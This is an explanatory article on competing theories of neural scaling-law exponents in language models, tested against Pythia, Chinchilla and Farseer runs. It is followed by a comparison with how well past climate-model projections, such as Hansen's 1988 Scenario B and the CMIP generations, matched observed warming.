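| Skills learned | Training examples needed | Predictions that need a skill not yet learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 39% |
| 2 | 660 | 24% |
| 4 | 2,600 | 13% |
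| 8 | 10,500 | 7.1% |
| 16 | 42,100 | 3.7% |

Further down the table, each doubling of the number of skills roughly halves the share of failures. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is 1. Doubling the number of skills also takes four times as much data, so the exponent for data is 0.5. More generally, if the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(α + 1)), the exponent is α for model size and α/(α + 1) for data.

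Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to match the model. In each of its 500 puzzles, the network has to determine whether the number of ones among three particular binary digits is odd or even, and some puzzles come up much more often than others. The network went from guessing to success quite suddenly on any single puzzle, but its average loss over all of them fell smoothly and roughly as a power law. The exponents were only approximately right. Loss generally fell faster with training steps than the formula predicts, which *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes as a usual failing of the model.

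For real text, the researchers used Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. Loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that the skills' frequencies fall with a slope of −1.083. To look for the skills, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped tokens whose predictions would improve with the same changes to the model's parameters. In one group, the tokens continued a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24.

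This test could hardly have failed, although Michaud and colleagues found the result encouraging. They put the uncertainty of the slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with any model-size exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, including both Kaplan's 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.34. On the puzzles, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1.

The relationship between the two exponents is a stricter test, because the formula requires the data exponent to be smaller than the model-size exponent. With Chinchilla's published model-size exponent of 0.34, the formula gives 0.25 for data, fairly close to the published 0.28. But Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit has a model-size exponent of 0.35, which implies 0.26 for data, while their fitted value is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.02. Kaplan's data exponent is also larger than its model-size exponent. Michaud and colleagues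 judged the results from different studies too messy to settle the matter.

They also named what was probably their riskiest assumption, that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Those tokens could depend on many skills, but a simpler explanation may be that learning is gradual.

Skills and surfaces may be two cases of a single model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* uses a mathematical model of how random points join into clusters. Depending on its settings, the model produces either many separate subtasks with power-law sizes or one dominant surface. So far, the evidence for this model comes from toy data.

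### From Zipf's law to the loss

The assumption that skills have power-law frequencies needs some support, and the natural place to look is Zipf's law, which says that the k-th most common word in a text appears roughly 1/k as often as the most common one.

In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply a similar law to unspecified "patterns" and picture learning as a boundary that moves from common patterns towards rare ones. They get the same data exponent as Michaud's group and show that it does not depend on how many examples each pattern requires. For model size, they multiply the exponent by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1. A factor of about 0.6 would reconcile the theory with the corrected Chinchilla exponents, but they assume the factor rather than derive it. They also present the allocation rules of Kaplan and Chinchilla as correct for different bottlenecks,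 but most of the gap between those rules came from how Kaplan's group counted parameters and trained its small models.

In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) gives a more careful derivation and proves each step. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length (Heaps' law). Because new words bring new information, the total information in a text is a steady amount per word plus a part that grows as a power of the text's length (Hilberg's hypothesis). A limited amount of training text contains only some of this information, and the missing part adds to the model's reducible loss.

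The last two links are easier to see in a toy text in which every statement consists of a fact's number and a yes or no that never changes for that fact. The first time a fact appears, a model can only guess the answer. After that, a model with a good memory always gets it right, so once trained, its only errors are on facts it has not seen. If some facts come up constantly and others hardly ever, these errors decline as a power law as the model sees more data.

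Researchers who compressed large collections of text found that the extra information grows with an exponent of about 0.8. Dębowski puts this value into the formulas above, gets exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size, and contrasts them with Kaplan's 0.095 and 0.076. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because the derivation concerns the reducible loss and Kaplan's exponents describe the whole loss. The predictions are higher than Kaplan's exponents but lower than the corrected Chinchilla values of 0.37 and 0.35. Dębowski doubts that a derivation of this sort can account for all the variation between published exponents.

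### How far back can a model look?

A recent theory based on two properties of text comes much closer to explaining the exponents. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that extra training data helps a model mainly by letting it use words from further back in the text.

The word "dog" makes "barked" more likely a few words later, and very slightly more likely fifty words later. To measure this for a whole collection of text, one counts how often each pair of tokens occurs n positions apart and subtracts the number expected by chance. Cagnetta and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, so each distance n gives a table of 67 million entries. They reduced each table to a single number that measures the strongest pattern in it. This number falls with distance as

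correlation at distance n ∝ n^(−β)

(This β is unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula.) A power law is plausible here because text has a nested structure, with phrases inside sentences and sentences inside paragraphs. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) notes that nested grammars typically produce power-law decay. If each word depended only on the few before it, correlations would decay exponentially.

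A model doesn't have access to the true correlations, only to those in its training data. Counts from D tokens contain random errors, and these shrink as 1/√D, so four times as much text halves them. At some distance the correlation becomes weaker than the error, and beyond it the model cannot tell a real connection from a coincidence. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives that distance, n*:

usable context n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

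The final ingredient is how much a longer context helps. Even a perfect predictor that sees the previous n tokens has some uncertainty about the next one. This uncertainty falls towards the irreducible loss as n grows, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it does so as a power law with exponent γ. Inserting the usable context gives the result:

reducible loss ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. The predicted exponent is 0.325 ÷ (2 × 0.88), or 0.185. Ten times the data makes the usable context 3.7 times as long, which removes about 35% of the reducible loss. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141 and ten times the data removes about 28%.

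The derivation rests on two assumptions about learning. The first is that a model cannot use distant words until correlations between pairs of tokens rise above the noise. Cagnetta and colleagues concede that this is not true in general, because in some artificial languages one type of network learns from less data than the argument allows. The second is that the model quickly learns to make good use of the words within reach. If it learned this slowly, the speed of that learning would set the exponent, rather than the patterns in the text. They expect shallow networks and linear models with fixed features to violate this second assumption. The theory therefore applies only to networks good enough for the text to be the limiting factor.

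### The test on stories and Wikipedia

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each collection, adjusting the learning rate and other settings for each amount. Most of the models had about 98 million parameters. For WikiText, they also trained models with 274 million and 600 million parameters to check that model size was not limiting the results.

Their most striking evidence is a set of curves showing, for each n, how the loss on tokens with exactly n tokens before them changes with the amount of training data. The curves differ because predictions with a longer context start to improve only with more data. Using only β and γ, the theory predicts how much to rescale each curve. After rescaling, the curves for TinyStories fell almost exactly on top of each other, as did those for WikiText.

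They also compared the predicted exponents with the slopes of the overall learning curves. Because the shortest contexts become a limitation as data grows, they used the best loss at each amount of data and fitted the slope to the smallest 5, 6 or more amounts.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted range | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, 5 smallest amounts of data | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
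| Measured, 8 smallest | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, 12 smallest | 0.149–0.175 | – |

This is much better than anything the earlier theories managed for language. Under the formula that Dębowski uses, the data exponent would equal γ itself, or 0.325 for the stories, far above the measured slope. When the fits for the two collections use the same number of data amounts, their measured ranges do not overlap, which supports the idea that the exponent depends on the text. (A rival theory predicts an exponent of one-third regardless of the text.)

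Two details complicate the match. On TinyStories, the slope gets shallower as the fit extends to larger amounts of data. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this once the usable context approaches the longest context a model can take in. An irreducible loss would also flatten the slope, and their fits do not subtract one, although the theory is about the reducible part. For a model built like Meta's Llama, the curves line up best with a β of about 0.65 instead of 0.88. That value would imply an exponent of 0.25, yet the model's overall learning curve agrees with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

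The test covered a small range by industrial standards. In the largest runs, the usable context was a few tens of tokens, at most a few sentences. Developers now train on trillions of tokens and build models that can take in more than 100,000 at once. The theory also covers only part of a scaling law. It gives the exponent for data but not the coefficient, so it cannot predict any particular model's loss, and it gives no exponent for model size or compute.

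### How independent is the prediction?

Cagnetta and colleagues describe their formula as a prediction "from first principles without any free parameters". The formula has no free parameters, but its inputs may not be independent of the outcome, because one of them comes from trained language models.

Counting pairs of tokens is enough to find β, but counting does not work for γ, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 10³⁹ contexts of ten tokens, and almost none of them occurs twice. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore took the model they had trained on the most data and measured how its loss fell from one position in the text to the next. A model's loss can never be lower than the true uncertainty, so it gives an upper limit on that uncertainty. For short contexts, this limit had stopped changing as they added data.

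The same family of models thus supplies both γ and the learning curve that γ helps to predict. The argument isn't circular, though, because γ comes from comparing a single model's predictions with short and long contexts, while the exponent comes from comparing models trained on different amounts of text. The arithmetic doesn't force γ to be 2β times the exponent, and β comes from counting alone. When Cagnetta and colleagues used values of β outside its margin of error, the rescaled curves visibly stopped overlapping for both collections.

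There is also decent evidence that γ depends on the text rather than the network. On TinyStories, several kinds of transformer gave compatible values, as did Mamba, a network of a different design, and a program that predicts by looking up matching passages, without a neural network. Earlier researchers found a value of 0.23 by compressing text, mostly news articles. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) instead measures how much information neighbouring stretches of text share. Its results correspond to a γ between about 0.24 and 0.43, but they varied with the text, the model and the method of estimation.

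It is less certain that one number describes the decline. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) found that losses from the Qwen and Llama models seem to fall faster than a power law over the first few tokens. This complicates the estimates of γ, which Cagnetta's group fitted to the first 16 tokens for the stories and only the first three for Wikipedia. Estimates of the uncertainty in text also converge extremely slowly as contexts get longer. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that an apparent power law could be an artifact of the limited lengths examined.

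In the climate calculation, the counterpart of β would be the absorption spectrum of carbon dioxide. γ is more like the cloud constants that Schneider's group fitted to detailed simulations instead of the temperature record. But γ is somewhat less independent of the prediction than those constants, because its value came from the largest training run, at the far end of the curve it was supposed to predict. A stricter test would be to measure both numbers on a small sample of text and publish the exponent before training on a much larger amount.

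WikiText offers a good test of the theory because its correlations do not follow a single power law. Their slope changes at a distance of about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the correlations at shorter distances. If the theory is right and γ stays the same, the scaling law for Wikipedia text should bend once there is enough data for a model to use context from more than 32 tokens back. The largest runs in the study did not reach that point.

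## Do the exponents come from the networks themselves?

Most theories in the previous section trace a power law in the loss to a power law in the data, such as the one that word frequencies follow. If data were the only source, a network trained on data without power laws should not follow a scaling law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on such data and still found scaling laws.

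### Power laws from a random walk

Their data came from a random graph of 8,192 points, with about 53,000 links between randomly chosen pairs. A random walk moves from point to point along randomly chosen links, and the sequence of points it visits is the training text. Most points have a similar number of links, about 13 on average, so no point appears vastly more often than the rest, unlike in English, where "the" does. Correlations between steps decay exponentially as the steps get further apart. To predict the next point, a network only has to learn the neighbours of the current one.

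The loss of small two-layer transformers on these walks fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. For data, the power law fitted with about 24 times less squared error than an exponential curve did. (Simply counting which point follows which would give a data exponent of 1, so the transformers improved more slowly than a counting table would.)

Barkeshli and colleagues then trained networks on increasingly realistic text, first from very simple language models, then from slightly better ones, and finally from web pages. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became more complex, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

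The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data doesn't, though the exponents for language could still come from the statistics of language. The experiment doesn't show what produces the power law. Since 2025, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has proposed three mechanisms, one each for a model's width, training time and depth.

### More features than dimensions

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers. The length of the list, often a few thousand, is the model's width. The model has to use these lists to represent more than 50,000 different tokens, as well as more abstract concepts. Researchers call each thing it represents a feature, and picture a feature as a direction in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

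A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to each other. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let some of the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. When one feature is active, those that overlap with it appear slightly active too. This interference adds to the loss.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that interference explains how loss depends on width. The geometry is simple. If an arrow of length 1 sits in a space of m dimensions, the squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The arrow's overlap with a second arrow is its coordinate in the second arrow's direction. For random directions, the squared overlap therefore also averages 1/m. The errors in their model grow with the square of the overlap, so

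loss from interference ∝ 1/m

Arranging the feature directions carefully barely reduces their overlap compared with choosing them at random. With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least 0.00098 in any arrangement, while the average squared overlap between random directions is 0.001.

They tested this on a small network trained to compress a list of up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and then restore it. One training setting controlled how many features the network kept. When it kept about as many features as it had dimensions, it dropped the rarer ones, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. This is essentially the skills theory of Michaud's group. When the network kept all the features and let them overlap, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, whether the frequencies declined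 as a power law, exponentially or linearly.

There is an exception for very uneven frequencies. If the k-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), then

exponent for width ≈ the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1)

Above a = 1.5, the data matter again. Token frequencies have an a of about 1, which is in the range where the data don't matter. Liu and colleagues found this rule by experiment and can explain its two extremes, but not the exact point where one changes to the other.

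They also examined four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the directions for tokens in the final layer shrank roughly as 1/m, and the fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, caution that this evidence covers only the final layer, with tokens counted as the features. The features in earlier layers and their frequencies are mostly unknown. If those frequencies fall steeply enough, the exponent for width would depend on the data.

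### Softmax and the one-third law

To predict the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With only two tokens, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 73% if its score is 1 higher, 99.3% if it is 5 higher, and 99.995% if it is 10 higher.

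A model can approach certainty only by spreading its scores far apart. But training adjusts the scores in proportion to the gap between the predicted and the correct probabilities, and that gap shrinks as the spread grows. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, show that this slowdown produces a power law. If s is the typical spread of the scores, the argument runs as follows:

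1. Once s is large, the model is nearly certain in most contexts. The remaining loss comes from near-ties, where the top two scores differ by only about 1. Doubling the spread halves the share of near-ties, so the loss is proportional to 1/s.
2. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s².
3. A quantity that grows at a rate of 1/s² grows as the cube root of time.

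Together these steps give

reducible loss ∝ (training time)^(−1/3)

With an exponent of one-third, halving the loss takes eight times as much training. The description in terms of near-ties follows *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026), by Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, who derived the exponent separately at Leipzig University.

"Training time" here means the number of steps, each weighted by its learning rate. If a developer trains on the text only once, every step uses new tokens, so data grows roughly in proportion to training time and the exponent for data should also be about 1/3.

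The law holds only in a middle stage of training, when the spread is large but still far below what the correct probabilities require. Near the end, the loss should fall exponentially instead. Kühn and colleagues also assume that each input has a single correct answer, which is rarely true of text. They warn that uncertain answers can hide the effect.

The Pythia models are well suited to a test because EleutherAI published copies of them from many points in training. After Liu and colleagues subtracted a constant from each model's loss, the curves for different sizes overlapped, with exponents close to 1/3. Contrary to the simple derivation, the loss kept falling at the same rate after the spread of the output scores stopped growing. Liu and colleagues suggested that training was still improving the direction of the network's parameters rather than their size.

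Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) offer a different explanation in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. Transformers also use softmax in attention, where it sets how much weight each earlier token gets. In the largest Pythia model, some attention scores keep growing roughly as the cube root of training time. The researchers then trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy another model's output scores directly, which bypasses the output softmax. The spread of its output scores levelled off, but some attention scores kept growing, and the late part of the loss curve still had an exponent of about 1/3.

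That rules out the output softmax as the only cause. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because any softmax that must learn near-certain choices could now account for the exponent.

### Many similar layers

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds an update to that list. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) asked what extra layers contribute.

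If the layers follow a smooth path from input to answer in small steps, more layers make the steps finer, and the loss of a fully trained network should fall as 1/depth³. If instead all the layers attempt roughly the same job, each with its own random error, the errors partly cancel when combined. The squared error of an average of ℓ independent estimates is 1/ℓ of the squared error of one estimate, so the loss should fall as 1/depth.

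The evidence favours averaging. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, 99.6% of tokens received small updates of similar size throughout the middle layers. Successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, which is inconsistent with a smooth path. If each layer built more abstract concepts from the previous layer's output, easy tokens should have stopped changing early. Only 0.4% of tokens did, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents.

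Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and got an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. That is far from 3, but an exponent near 1 doesn't prove averaging. In their experiments, small networks learning a smooth path also had an exponent near 1 early in training, before it rose to 3. The researchers acknowledge that they did not derive the split between width and depth from first principles and that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

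### One formula and a one-sixth exponent

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add the three effects together:

L = L₀ + a/t^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ

L₀ is the irreducible loss, t is training time, m is width and ℓ is the number of layers. Physicists call it universality when very different materials follow power laws with the same exponents. Liu and Gore propose that transformers are similar, in that changing the text or design details changes the coefficients a, b and c but not the exponents.

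The exponent for compute follows in two steps. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, the loss is lowest when width and depth keep a constant ratio. N then grows as m³, so the width and depth terms both shrink as N^(−1/3). With data D in place of training time, the formula becomes

L = L₀ + A/N^(1/3) + B/D^(1/3)

This is the Chinchilla formula with both exponents set to 1/3. Because they are equal, the best way to spend more compute is to increase model size and data by the same factor, so each grows as C^(1/2). The reducible loss then falls as C^(1/2 × −1/3), or

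reducible loss ∝ C^(−1/6)

With an exponent of 1/6, ten times the compute removes 32% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes 64 times the compute. The exponent, about 0.167, lies within the range of 0.155 to 0.178 that the Chinchilla formula gives. The prediction that model and data grow equally also agrees with Chinchilla, though any theory with two equal exponents would predict that.

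The theory does not supply the coefficients, so Liu and Gore have to fit them. Their fits give a best ratio of about 36 tokens per parameter for the Chinchilla runs, 21 for Farseer (a separately designed family of models), and 60 ± 38 for Pythia. Climate scientists can calculate the coefficient of 5.35 in the forcing formula from laboratory data, but AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate A or B.

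The exponents may also be less universal than their name suggests. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small networks bottlenecked by superposition and found an exponent of about 1 for training time, whatever the data. Liu and Gore take this as preliminary evidence that other sets of fixed exponents exist.

### Tests on Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer

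Most of their fits hold the exponents at the predicted values. As a check, they also let the exponents vary:

| Models | Exponent for | Predicted | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

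Liu and Gore call the Chinchilla and Farseer values "broadly consistent" with the theory. That seems fair for data and depth, but the width exponent is about two standard errors too low, and Farseer's exponent for parameters is about three too low. They add that Pythia has too few model sizes for them to conclude much about width and depth. In Farseer, width and depth always grow together, so nobody can separate their effects. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

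The way Liu and Gore selected runs may also favour those that suit the theory. Because the formula should hold only for well-trained models, they left out the 10 of 245 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 of 404 Farseer runs with the highest loss. They chose how many to drop by finding the number that gave the least uncertainty in the coefficients, with the exponents already fixed at the predicted values.

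Such choices especially affect the data exponent. Hoffmann's group published 0.28 for the Chinchilla runs. Later fits to runs recovered from the same paper gave 0.30, 0.34 and 0.37, depending on the formula used and the runs excluded. One-third is near the middle of these values, but the runs can't determine the exponent with any precision.

### 35% or 54%?

The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which starts from the statistics of language, predicts much smaller data exponents of about 0.14 to 0.19. The difference is large in practice:

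| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Reducible loss removed by ten times the data | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language statistics, Wikipedia | 0.141 | 28% | 136 times |
| Language statistics, children's stories | 0.185 | 35% | 42 times |
| Chinchilla, published fit | 0.28 | 48% | 12 times |
| One-third law | 0.333 | 54% | 8 times |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.37 | 57% | 6.5 times |

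These numbers do not yet directly contradict each other, because the Chinchilla models trained on a different collection of text, whose statistics Cagnetta's group did not measure. Cagnetta's group also studied the lowest loss a network can reach with a fixed amount of text and ample compute, whereas the one-third law describes how fast the loss falls during training. But one pass through a text can't produce a lower loss than the best possible use of that text. If the best possible loss falls with an exponent of 0.185, a training curve with an exponent of 1/3 would eventually drop below it. So if both laws describe the same text, at least one must eventually stop holding.

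Liu and Gore suggest that the two explanations apply to different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probabilities over many tokens, softmax is almost linear, and the exponent reflects the data. Later, the probabilities become concentrated and the one-third law applies.

This is possible, but it is odd that the smaller exponent would appear first. When errors from two causes add up, the one that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates, so the smaller exponent should appear later. The reconciliation works only if the limit from language statistics disappears at some point, perhaps once the model can use all the context it can take in. On the children's stories, the measured slope became shallower with more data, but it would have to become steeper for Liu and Gore's account to hold.

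That flattening could come from the irreducible loss that Cagnetta's fits leave out. In their paper on attention, Liu and colleagues object to the omission, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out this loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Suppose the irreducible and reducible parts of the loss both start at 1, and the reducible part follows the one-third law. Ten times the data cuts the total from 2 to 1.46. Fitting a plain power law to those two totals gives an exponent of 0.14.

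The objection is serious, but it does not show that 1/3 is correct. Cagnetta and colleagues also fitted a plain power law when they estimated γ, the rate at which longer context reduces uncertainty. Allowing for irreducible loss would probably raise their predicted exponents along with the measured ones, and it is unclear whether the two would still agree.

### Which experiment would decide?

The clearest test would be to train the same transformer on several texts with very different statistics, and continue well into the stage where its predictions are concentrated. The slopes should stay different if the data determine the exponent, but all approach 1/3 if softmax does. Artificial text would be best, because its designer knows the irreducible loss exactly and can choose statistics for which Cagnetta's formula predicts an exponent of, say, 0.1 or 0.6.

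Existing results are mixed. The slopes for stories and Wikipedia differed, as the data theory predicts. In experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues, the data exponent barely changed as they simplified language, which looks more like universality. But it stayed near 0.5 instead of 1/3, and it was 0.75 for the random graph.

Researchers could also keep the text the same and change the network. A design that avoids softmax in both the attention and the output should not follow the one-third law. Under the data theory, the exponent should stay the same as long as the new network learns equally well from the context within its reach. Shi and colleagues suggest testing the width law by altering the width or the feature frequencies and checking whether measured interference predicts the change in loss.

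A third experiment would separate the effect of training time from that of data by training repeatedly on the same text. Liu and Gore argue that pre-training is limited mainly by the number of steps, so reusing a large and varied enough dataset should keep lowering the loss. In Cagnetta's theory, repeated training cannot reveal correlations that are too weak to detect in that amount of text, so the loss should level off until the developer adds more text.

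## How well have the two kinds of forecast done?

Modellers can tune a climate model towards past warming, but they could not have tuned a projection published in 1970 to the temperatures of later decades.

### Seventeen old projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave future temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentrations they were based on. They found 11 papers with 14 projections and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

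The comparison covered each of the 17 projections from its publication to the end of 2017, or to its last year if that came sooner. A projection counted as consistent if the difference between its warming trend and the observed one could be zero, given the uncertainties in both. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four showed too much warming, and three showed too little.

They also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one no better than assuming no warming scores 0. A projection with 50% too much warming scores about 0.5. The average was 0.69.

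The early projections deserve particular credit, because in the 1970s the world seemed to have been cooling for decades. John Sawyer of the UK's Met Office expected 0.6 °C of warming between 1969 and 2000. The observed figure was 0.51 to 0.56 °C, according to Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*

### Dividing warming by forcing

Eight of the 17 projections assumed a forcing that grew much faster or more slowly than the real one. To test the models' physics separately from their guesses about emissions, Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming each model produced for a given increase in forcing:

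implied response = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is in degrees per doubling. Suppose a model warms by 0.6 °C while its forcing rises by 1.2 watts per square metre, and the real Earth warms by 0.4 °C while its forcing rises by 0.8. Both have an implied response of 1.85 °C, so the model got the climate's response right, and its 50% excess warming came from overestimating emissions.

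On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Gavin Schmidt, who co-authored the study, wrote in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the models "did remarkably well".

The rise from ten to 14 overstates the improvement, because the average skill score was 0.69 on both measures. The real forcing is uncertain, mainly because of aerosols, so dividing by it widens the error bars and makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection scored 0.84 for warming over time and 0.51 for warming per unit of forcing. The second score had a range from −0.11 to 0.94, and the projection still counted as consistent.

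| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| J. Murray Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, first report | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, second report | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The three projections that failed the forcing test did so for different reasons. Mitchell's temperatures were nearly right because two errors cancelled. His calculation made the climate respond too strongly, but he also underestimated the forcing. Several other projections from the 1970s had a milder form of the same problem. They left out the delay in warming while the ocean takes up heat, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

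Rasool and Schneider's model warmed too little in response to carbon dioxide. According to Schmidt, they had omitted the cooling of the stratosphere and the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider found the problem in 1975, and his 1981 projection was far more accurate.

The third failure, Hansen's Scenario C, shows a limit of the method, which divides warming by the change in forcing. The scenario's forcing barely changed after 2000, but a model keeps warming for years after forcing levels off because the ocean warms slowly, so the calculated response is too large.

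### Hansen's Scenario B

In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published projections from one of the first modern climate models, which featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress that year. Scenario A assumed exponential growth in emissions, Scenario B slower growth, and Scenario C drastic cuts. Hansen's group called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

Scenario B projected about 54% more warming from 1988 to 2017 than actually occurred. It overshot because it assumed too much methane and too high a level of halocarbons, a group of industrial gases that countries restricted under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. With these gases included, the scenario's forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing. Its carbon dioxide projection did not cause the excess, since it was 401 parts per million for 2016, compared with an actual 404.

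Hansen's projection is the standard example of sound physics with wrong inputs, but the arithmetic only partly supports that description. If warming is proportional to forcing, correct inputs would have reduced the excess from 54% to about 21% (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21), so wrong inputs explain a little more than half of the miss. The remaining 21% is within the uncertainty, so Hausfather and colleagues count the model as consistent. But the model also had a climate sensitivity of 4.2 °C, well above today's best estimate of 3 °C, which would also make it project too much warming.

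Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and longtime critic of climate forecasts, commented under Schmidt's article that the study had confirmed the obvious: "the Hansen forecasts ran hot." He is right in the sense that Scenario B was a poor guide to the temperature in 2017. Dividing by forcing instead tests whether the model would have done well with the actual emissions as input.

The second IPCC report projected the 2016 carbon dioxide concentration almost exactly, at 405 parts per million, but it projected warming about 28% slower than observed between 1990 and 2016. Correcting the inputs would not fix this error, which Hausfather attributes partly to the report's climate sensitivity of 2.5 °C, lower than modern estimates.

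Scenario B looks more accurate now than it did in 2017. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists update every year, puts observed warming from 1984 to 2025 at 0.23 °C per decade and Scenario B's at 0.29 °C, about 26% higher. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because their start years differ, but the warm years since 2017 have helped narrow the gap.

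### Newer models and the heat of 2026

Those warm years have made it harder to tell whether newer models project too much or too little warming. In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* (2025), Hausfather compared the last three generations of models with observed temperatures up to October 2025.

| Models | Known forcing up to | Average warming since 1970, compared with observations | Observed warming in recent years |
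|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3, run around 2004 | 2000 | about the same | faster than the models' range |
| CMIP5, run around 2011 | 2005 | about 10% faster | faster than the models' range |
| CMIP6, run around 2020 | 2014 | about 23% faster | slightly faster than the average model |

The oldest models look best in the third column, but most of the years since 1970 had already passed when modellers ran them. The forecasts begin around 2004 for CMIP3 and 2011 for CMIP5. Since those dates, the Earth has warmed faster than nearly all of those models projected.

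It is too early to call this a failure. The Earth warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the last 15 years of the comparison, but that period began with a strong La Niña, which temporarily cools the planet, and ended soon after an El Niño, which warms it. Hausfather and others put the human-caused part at 0.27 °C per decade. An earlier mismatch arose between 1998 and 2012, when warming seemed to slow and critics said the models projected too much warming. Much of that gap later closed, because part of it came from natural variability and part from a change in how ships and buoys measured sea temperature.

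November 2026 was 2.05 °C warmer than the late 19th century in the European dataset ERA5, the first month above 2 °C in that record (Hausfather 2026, *The first month above 2C*). The month was 0.59 °C above the long-term trend, and a record El Niño accounts for much of the jump. The trend now stands at 1.48 °C and is rising by 0.34 °C per decade. In *State of the climate* (2026), Hausfather expects warming of about 1.52 °C for the whole of 2026 across six datasets, followed by about 1.7 °C in 2027.

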